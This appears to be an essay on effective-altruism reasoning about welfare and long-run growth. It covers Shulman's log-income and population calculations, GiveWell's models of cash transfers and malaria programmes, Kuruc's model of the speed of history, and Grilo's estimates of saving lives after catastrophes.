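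The same reader doubted that humanity's productive capacity grows in proportion to GDP, which also changes when people start paying for favours they used to swap. In what appears to be his reply, Shulman agreed that total output has diminishing returns and said he often used its logarithm for that reason. The logarithm of total output differs from total log income because, in the example, it rises by the same small amount whoever gets the $500. It could still be a reasonable measure of what humanity can build.

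### What the poor gain from world growth

In January 2014, Shulman used log income to compare giving cash to the very poor with a general rise in world income. The comparison mattered to people who planned to donate part of their salary and wondered whether their work did more good than their donations.

According to GiveWell, people in Kenya eligible for money from GiveDirectly consumed an average of $0.65 a day, with a median of $0.55. Shulman adjusted these figures for lower Kenyan prices and got $431 and $365 a year. World output per person in 2012 was $11,964. Raising one recipient's income by 1% therefore costs about $4, and raising the average person's by 1% costs about $120. The second cost is 28 times the first using the recipients' mean and 33 times using their median, so an equal gain in log income costs about 30 times as much through growth that raises all incomes by the same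 percentage.

The ratio is much smaller if everyone gains the same number of dollars, because a dollar makes a big difference to the many people who are poor. Shulman put the cost at three to four times that of giving to people with incomes of around $300. He thought few things other than near-universal vaccines spread their benefits so evenly. Energy comes closer to the equal-percentage case, and food probably falls in between. Foreign aid changes little, since rich countries give away less than 0.5% of their income.

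The factor of 30 compares dollars of extra income, but a dollar of spending may produce more or less than a dollar of income. Karnofsky had said in August that public spending on research seemed to repay itself several times over. If each dollar spent on research adds $5 to world income, it yields about a sixth as much log income as a dollar given to a GiveDirectly recipient. Research would need to add about $30 per dollar spent to match the cash transfer.

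Shulman stressed that this is a short-run comparison. He thought long-run effects were more important, and total output probably matters more than log income for technological progress and future growth. On that view, a dollar of income in California might be worth more than the factor of 30 suggests, but he did not estimate how much more.

### When spending changes the population

Log income also fails when spending changes how many people exist. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes no sense as the welfare of someone who has died or was never born. On 2 January 2014, Shulman proposed setting that welfare at zero and measuring the welfare of a living person for a year as

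welfare = *s* + log(income) − log(subsistence income).

Here *s* is the value of a year lived on the lowest income that keeps a person alive, which he took to be $120. He used logarithms to base 10, so a tenfold rise in income adds 1 and a doubling adds 0.3.

To find a value for *s*, he imagined a choice between living on $120 a year and taking a gamble that would lead to either death or an income of nearly $38,000, which is worth 2.5 more than subsistence. Someone who finds a 50% risk of death just acceptable has an *s* of 2.5, because a 50% chance of a life worth 2.5 + 2.5 is worth 2.5. Someone who would accept at most a five-in-six risk has an *s* of 0.5. Shulman left the true value open, but it matters a great deal for charity. For a person with $400 a year, one year of life is worth as much as 3.4 doublings of income if *s* is 0.5, ten if it is 2.5, and 35 if it is 10.

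Shulman applied the formula to the world income distribution of 2008. Average welfare was about 1.2 plus *s*. If everyone had the average American income, it would be 2.62 plus *s*, a gain of about 1.4 per person. Doubling the world's population at existing incomes would add 1.7 for each person now alive, even if *s* is only 0.5. Anyone who simply adds up welfare should therefore prefer increasing the population to raising incomes, and could end up preferring a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Shulman pointed this out, and added that people who reason this way should care more about the long run anyway.

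*Doubling world GDP versus doubling utility*, a post on the free migration blog Open Borders, accepted the formula and concluded that a high value of existence favours fighting malaria over reforms that make living people richer, including open borders, but does not change how those reforms compare with each other. The advantage of saving lives, however, depends on the August question about births. If parents respond to each child saved by having one fewer, the population does not grow, and the remaining benefit is the value of the saved child's life to that child and the family.

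### Karnofsky on the far future

By 2014, people who cared about the far future were asking why GiveWell said so little about it. In an email exchange published as Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014), Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous". He said this was because his views were hard to convey, not because of public relations.

Karnofsky set out his views on 3 July in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He broadly accepted that most of the good people do may come from effects on future generations, but he gave only limited weight to the "astronomical waste" argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that space settlement could support so many lives that even a small change in the chance of reaching that future outweighs everything else. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in this, but it relied on detailed predictions about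 a distant future, and he would not let such predictions dominate his decisions.

He also did not think that caring about the far future obliges donors to work on preventing catastrophes. The steam engine and most other developments that turned out well for later generations came from people with more immediate aims. People also learn more from practical projects, because they can see the results. A donor who sees few good ways to make an enormous difference to the future may therefore do best by making a small, reliable improvement to the present.

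The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. Almost everyone in the past worked towards near-term aims, so most successes would have come from such people even if planning for the far future had worked better whenever anyone tried it. In the comments, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, said that how good the future is matters, not how soon it arrives. Faster technology clearly helps over a few decades, but the claim that it improves the far future needs a separate argument. The economist Robin Hanson suggested saving money for later. Karnofsky doubted that he could write instructions today that would still make sense in 100 years.

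Karnofsky did think catastrophic risk was a promising field for donors, and GiveWell was investigating it through its GiveWell Labs project. That project has since become a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, which has reprinted Karnofsky's *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014) on its site.

### GiveWell's models since then

GiveWell now measures programmes in units close to those Shulman used. According to GiveWell (2026), one unit of value is a doubling of consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, which costs about $330 to provide. GiveWell compares this with preventing a death by using "moral weights", which serve the same purpose as Shulman's *s*. Its benchmark counts only the recipients' extra consumption and leaves out health and wider economic benefits. As of May 2026, a programme had to do six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark to get funding.

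GiveWell's malaria models have also counted the extra income that protected children may earn as adults. In one earlier version, this income made up 14% to 43% of the total value, depending on the charity and region. GiveWell assumed the gains would begin after ten years and discounted them by 4% a year.

Indirect effects have changed GiveWell's view of cash transfers more than its view of any other programme. GiveWell (2024) revised its model of GiveDirectly's main programme to include deaths prevented, longer-run consumption and effects on people who receive no money. The new estimate was three to four times the old one. GiveDirectly attributed the rise to new evidence on local economies, consumption and child mortality. The update on long-run consumption accounted for a small part of the rise, increasing each of GiveWell's five estimates by 8% to 15%.

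GiveWell also discounts surprising results. A trial in Kenya found that GiveDirectly's transfers cut deaths of children under five by 45%. In *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, GiveWell halves this effect and notes that even the full figure would not change its overall estimate much. With all of these additions, cash is still worth only three to four times the benchmark, below the bar of six. The additions also cover a far shorter timescale than the one proposed in August 2013, since they include effects on recipients, their neighbours and their children but not on what a country will look like in 100 or 1,000 years.

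## The long-run effects of saving a life, 2018 and after

In October 2018, Shulman tried to calculate how helping one person affects the world thousands of years later, a question Karnofsky had doubted GiveWell could usefully study. In 2013, Shulman had listed population and technology among his possible proxies for long-run value, and he now combined the two in a single calculation. To avoid forecasting, he started with a child saved in the distant past and counted the effects up to the present.

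The argument in his 17 October post on Reflective Disequilibrium relies on ancient populations having been tiny. Adding one person to a population of *n* raises it by a fraction 1/*n*. If more people do more work and have more chances to invent things, technology advances slightly faster while that person is alive. Every later stage of history, including the crowded modern world, then arrives slightly sooner.

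### A drowning child 10,000 years ago

Shulman imagined someone rescuing a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when the world had perhaps 7 million people. He assumed that the rescue adds 20 years of life, during which the population is one seven-millionth larger. He reduced the effect on output and technology to one ten-millionth, because an extra person does not bring extra land or tools, though he noted that increasing returns could raise it. Over 20 years, this speeds up progress by a total of 1/500,000 of a year, or about a minute. With 7 billion people alive, reaching the present a minute sooner is worth about 14,000 life-years, 700 times the child's 20.

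A general form of this sum is

life-years gained by today = *f* × *T* × (population now − population then) / population then.

*f* is the fraction of 1/*n* that carries over to progress (0.7 in Shulman's example), and *T* is the number of years the extra person counts for. The formula subtracts the ancient population because moving history forward by a minute replaces a minute at the old population with a minute at the new one. The table applies the formula to rounded population figures, using Shulman's *f* and *T* throughout.

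| Date of rescue | World population | Indirect gain by today (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago | 7 million | 14,000 |
| Year 1 | 200 million | 480 |
| 1800 | 1 billion | 84 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 25 |
| Today | 7 billion | 0 |

Saving a life today has had no indirect effect yet, because the population hasn't had time to grow any sooner as a result. Counting the next few decades adds little. If the population grows from 7.6 billion in 2018 to 10.1 billion in 2061, a child saved in 2018 who lives through those 43 years adds at most about ten life-years beyond the child's own. This assumes that faster progress makes the population grow sooner, which is doubtful now that people tend to have fewer children as they get richer.

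Shulman thought the calculation also showed that ancient people could do more good than we tend to assume. A modern donor is richer and can save more lives, but the population has grown by a larger factor than income has. Suppose people 10,000 years ago had a thirtieth of today's average income and could save only a thirtieth as many lives. Each life they saved would still have increased the population by a proportion a thousand times larger than a life saved today.

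### Food limits and empty continents

Shulman chose 20 years because he assumed Malthusian conditions, in which food supply limits population, and fewer births or more deaths eventually offset any extra people. He thought saving a child could raise the population for anywhere from a fraction of a lifetime to a couple of lifetimes (counting the child's own children), depending on how often famine struck. Famines did not come every year, and populations rose and fell over decades. The boost to technology can last much longer. If an extra farmer helps develop a better way of storing grain, others can keep using it after the population has returned to its limit, which is now slightly higher.

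It is unclear how often food limited population. The history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) accepts Malthus's logic but warns against assuming that his premises were generally correct at any given time. *The Population Paradox* (Estrada, 2019) describes a puzzle about growth rates. The human population barely grew for most of the past 150,000 years, yet the populations of twentieth-century hunter-gatherers and other subsistence peoples, the best available stand-ins for our ancestors, did grow. If people had multiplied at those rates only since farming began, the world would now have many orders of magnitude more people.

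Long periods of growth with occasional disasters would fit both facts. The effect of a saved life then depends on the type of disaster. A famine that cuts a village to the number its land can feed wipes out the effect of having one more person. But if an epidemic kills a third of everyone, a village that was 1% larger because of a saved life stays 1% larger. In that case the boost could last for many generations, and 20 years would be far too short.

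Shulman gave a much higher figure for saving a child among the first people to cross from Eurasia into the Americas. He thought this could have produced many millions of life-years by now. These settlers had plenty of land, so the child's descendants could multiply for centuries before running short of food. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 settlers grew by 1% a year until they numbered 10 million, which would take over 900 years. With one more settler at the start, the population would reach 10 million about a tenth of a year sooner, a gain of a million life-years even without any effect on technology. If there were only 100 settlers, the gain would be 10 million life-years.

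### Supporting an inventor instead

In a second post two days later, Shulman argued that an ancient altruist could have done far more by supporting innovation than by saving lives. He suggested that even today, someone working on innovation contributes ten times as much to technology as the average person.

Shulman thought the gap used to be much wider because so few people did this work. The world now spends about 2.2% of its income on research and development, but in ancient times the share going to similar work might have been 1/50,000, about a thousand times smaller. If each doubling of research effort yields the same gain, a thousandfold cut in effort makes the next researcher a thousand times as useful. He used a factor of only 100. Multiplying that by the original ten makes an extra ancient innovator worth as much to long-run growth as 1,000 saved children.

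These factors are guesses, but they fit his view of where inventions came from. If 2% of today's activity contributes ten times its share, it produces about a fifth of all progress. If 1/50,000 of ancient activity contributed 1,000 times its share, it produced 2% of progress, and the rest came from people doing other jobs. Cost does not change the comparison much. When most people lived near subsistence, supporting a scholar or craftsman cost more than keeping a poor person alive, but far less than 1,000 times as much.

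Shulman also pointed out that small improvements sped up development more when progress was slow. If productivity grows by 0.1% a year, an invention that raises it by 0.1% saves a year of progress. If it grows by 3% a year, saving a year takes a 3% gain. A 0.1% improvement 10,000 years ago may therefore have done as much for growth today as a 3% improvement ten years ago. This overstates the inventor's effect if someone else would soon have found the same thing. An invention that a neighbour would have made five years later adds only what people can do with it in those five years.

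Nobody in 500 CE could have foreseen the industrial revolution, and Shulman accepted that it would be unfair to give ancient people the benefit of hindsight. But he thought they could have noticed that improvements last. For example, the Romans saw crops arrive from other parts of the world and permanently improve their farming. They could not have known how far such improvements would go, but a very large gain can have a high expected value even if it is unlikely. Someone who gave innovation only a 1 in 100 chance of working as Shulman described would still expect it to do ten times as much for growth as saving a child.

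### What a faster history is worth

Shulman saw his first calculation as a historical version of Bostrom's (2003) argument in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling space loses all the lives that people could have lived there that year. In Shulman's version, today's 7 billion people take the place of the space settlers. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in choosing what to do. Shulman concluded that its basic logic had held in the past in at least some areas.

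Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed. If civilisation could last ten billion years at a steady size, a year's delay loses one ten-billionth of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10,000 times as much.

It is also possible that a faster history does not contain any more life. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, used a standard growth model in which people produce ideas and ideas raise productivity. With *A* for the level of technology, *N* for population, and *θ* and *β* as constants, technology grows at the rate

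(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *θN* / *A*^*β*.

Integrating this from a starting level *A*₀ gives

*A*^*β* = *A*₀^*β* + *βθ* × (life-years lived so far).

Population and time no longer appear separately, so the level of technology depends only on how many life-years people have lived. Kuruc imagines 20 billion people who each live for 100 years, and an invention that takes a trillion life-years to reach. If half of them live in the first century and half in the second, the invention comes after 100 years. If they all live at once, it comes after 50 years. Either way, people live a trillion life-years without the invention and a trillion with it.

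Whether Shulman's child adds life-years in the long run therefore depends on how history ends. If an asteroid ends it on a fixed date, reaching each stage sooner leaves more time for the last one, which adds life-years as long as the population is larger then than it was at the start. If history instead ends at a particular level of technology, because someone invents a weapon that kills everyone, the weapon also arrives a minute sooner. In Kuruc's model, people live the same number of life-years before the weapon however fast they reach it, so the 14,000 life-years gained by today disappear by the end. If the child contributes as much to technology as anyone else, even the child's own 20 years add nothing to the total. With Shulman's *f* of 0.7, the net gain over all of history is six life-years.

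Kuruc cites a forecasting exercise in which experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, but only a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes. These estimates suggest that most of the risk comes from human activity, like a weapon, rather than from nature, like an asteroid. But technology can also make the world safer, and if it does, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. In an earlier draft, *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (2024), Kuruc compared history to a conveyor belt and wrote that to judge the effect of speeding it up, "we must know what's at the end".

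Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. If progress brings the end of humanity forward by a year, people get many slightly better years but lose a whole year at the end, and the loss can outweigh the gains.

Kuruc's result is exact only if doubling the population doubles the rate of discovery. If people duplicate each other's work, each person in a larger population has less knowledge than someone at the same point in a slower history. If people forget things, living closer together in time helps. Kuruc suspects that the benefits of working together outweigh duplication when populations are small, which would favour Shulman's ancient child.

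Shulman distinguished between speeding up growth and changing the character of a society. He thought a speed-up is relatively easy to pass on over long periods, while attempts to shape what people will do once they reach a given level of technology tend to lose influence over time. A Roman who wanted factory owners to treat their workers well would have had to pass the message down through dozens of generations. But if history ends with a dangerous invention, a speed-up adds almost nothing, and what matters is how people behave when they get it. Influence may not always fade, either. Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity settles permanently on some set of values, improving those values beforehand could matter for millions of years.

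Even a speed-up may not last if some steps can't happen before a certain date. For instance, if farming had to wait for the end of the last ice age, people who were a minute ahead before then would have waited a minute longer.

### Which lives matter most for growth

The effect of saving a child also depends on whether the parents then have fewer children. The researcher David Roodman reviewed the evidence and concluded that where women have about two children each, saving one child prevents almost one later birth, so the population hardly changes. Where couples do little to limit births, as in Niger and Mali, he thought it more plausible that each child saved prevents a third to a half of a birth. The main reason there may be biological, since a mother whose baby survives keeps breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy.

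Ancient farmers probably had more in common with couples in Niger and Mali. If each life saved prevented a third of a birth, Shulman's 14,000 life-years would fall to about 9,300. *What is the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell top life-saving charities*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to Shulman's post and Roodman's report and suggests that replacement births could halve the life-years these charities add per dollar. A commenter replied that adjusting for births while ignoring long-run effects would be a mistake. The questioner agreed and changed the text.

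Location may matter even more. For *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (2026), Buera, Kornejew and colleagues used AI language models to extract 54,079 technological innovations, with their dates and places, from Wikipedia. For almost all of human history, a single continent accounted for more than half of the world's innovations. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half. Buera and colleagues concluded that innovation does not depend on scale alone.

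This leaves the average contribution per person unchanged, but it means that people differ widely from it. If a continent with 20% of the population produces 60% of the innovations, a person there contributes three times the average and a person elsewhere contributes half. One of Shulman's examples was a child in a Middle Eastern farming community 10,000 years ago. This was a good place to choose, because the data show the centre of innovation moving to the Near East and Asia in the Neolithic. The first Americans lived far from that centre, so most of the millions of life-years he credited to them must have come from their descendants.

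The more serious problem is that an extra person may contribute less than the average person already there. If innovation depends mainly on a few workshops, cities or trading networks, an extra farmer may add little to it, and *f* could be well below 0.7. Buera and colleagues also found that population explains little of the variation in innovations per head among 17 advanced economies since 1870. This doesn't count against Shulman, because innovations per head would not depend on population if innovation were proportional to it. The ancient data are also thin. Buera and colleagues count an invention only if it has a Wikipedia article, and they could check their counts against patents only for recent decades.

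In *Helping animals or saving human lives in high income countries*, Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether it is worth paying more to save lives where people are most productive. Saving a life costs more in a rich country, but people there produce more and live longer, so he thinks the extra cost may be worth it if one looks only at growth.

### Saving lives after a catastrophe

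Grilo also applied Shulman's reasoning to catastrophes in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, posted in April 2024. He assumed that the long-run benefit of saving a life is inversely proportional to the population at the time. If a catastrophe leaves one person in 1,000 alive, saving a life is then worth 1,000 times as much as it is now. But worse catastrophes are less likely, and Grilo assumed that the chance of the population shrinking by more than a factor of *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^*α*. Using predictions by people with excellent forecasting records, he estimated *α* at 0.153. He concluded that the expected value of saving lives is 35% as high for a thousandfold fall in population as in normal times.

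That figure compares ranges of equal width, so a fall by a factor of 1,000 to 1,001 is treated the same as a fall by a factor of one to two. The answer changes if the ranges are wider for worse catastrophes. In Grilo's model, a catastrophe that leaves between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 people alive is 35% as likely as one that leaves at least one in ten. Each life saved in it is worth about 1,000 times as much, so the expected value is about 350 times higher. His assumptions therefore do not support his conclusion that saving lives in normal times is better.

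Owen, a commenter, objected to the power law itself, under which extinction is almost impossible. The very largest events are often bigger than a power law predicts because they have a different cause, and Owen thought a powerful new technology could be such a cause. Grilo replied that the probability of extremely deadly wars falls faster than a power law predicts. In another exchange on the forum, Grilo agreed that Shulman had not been arguing that saving lives in normal times is among the most cost-effective ways to improve the far future.
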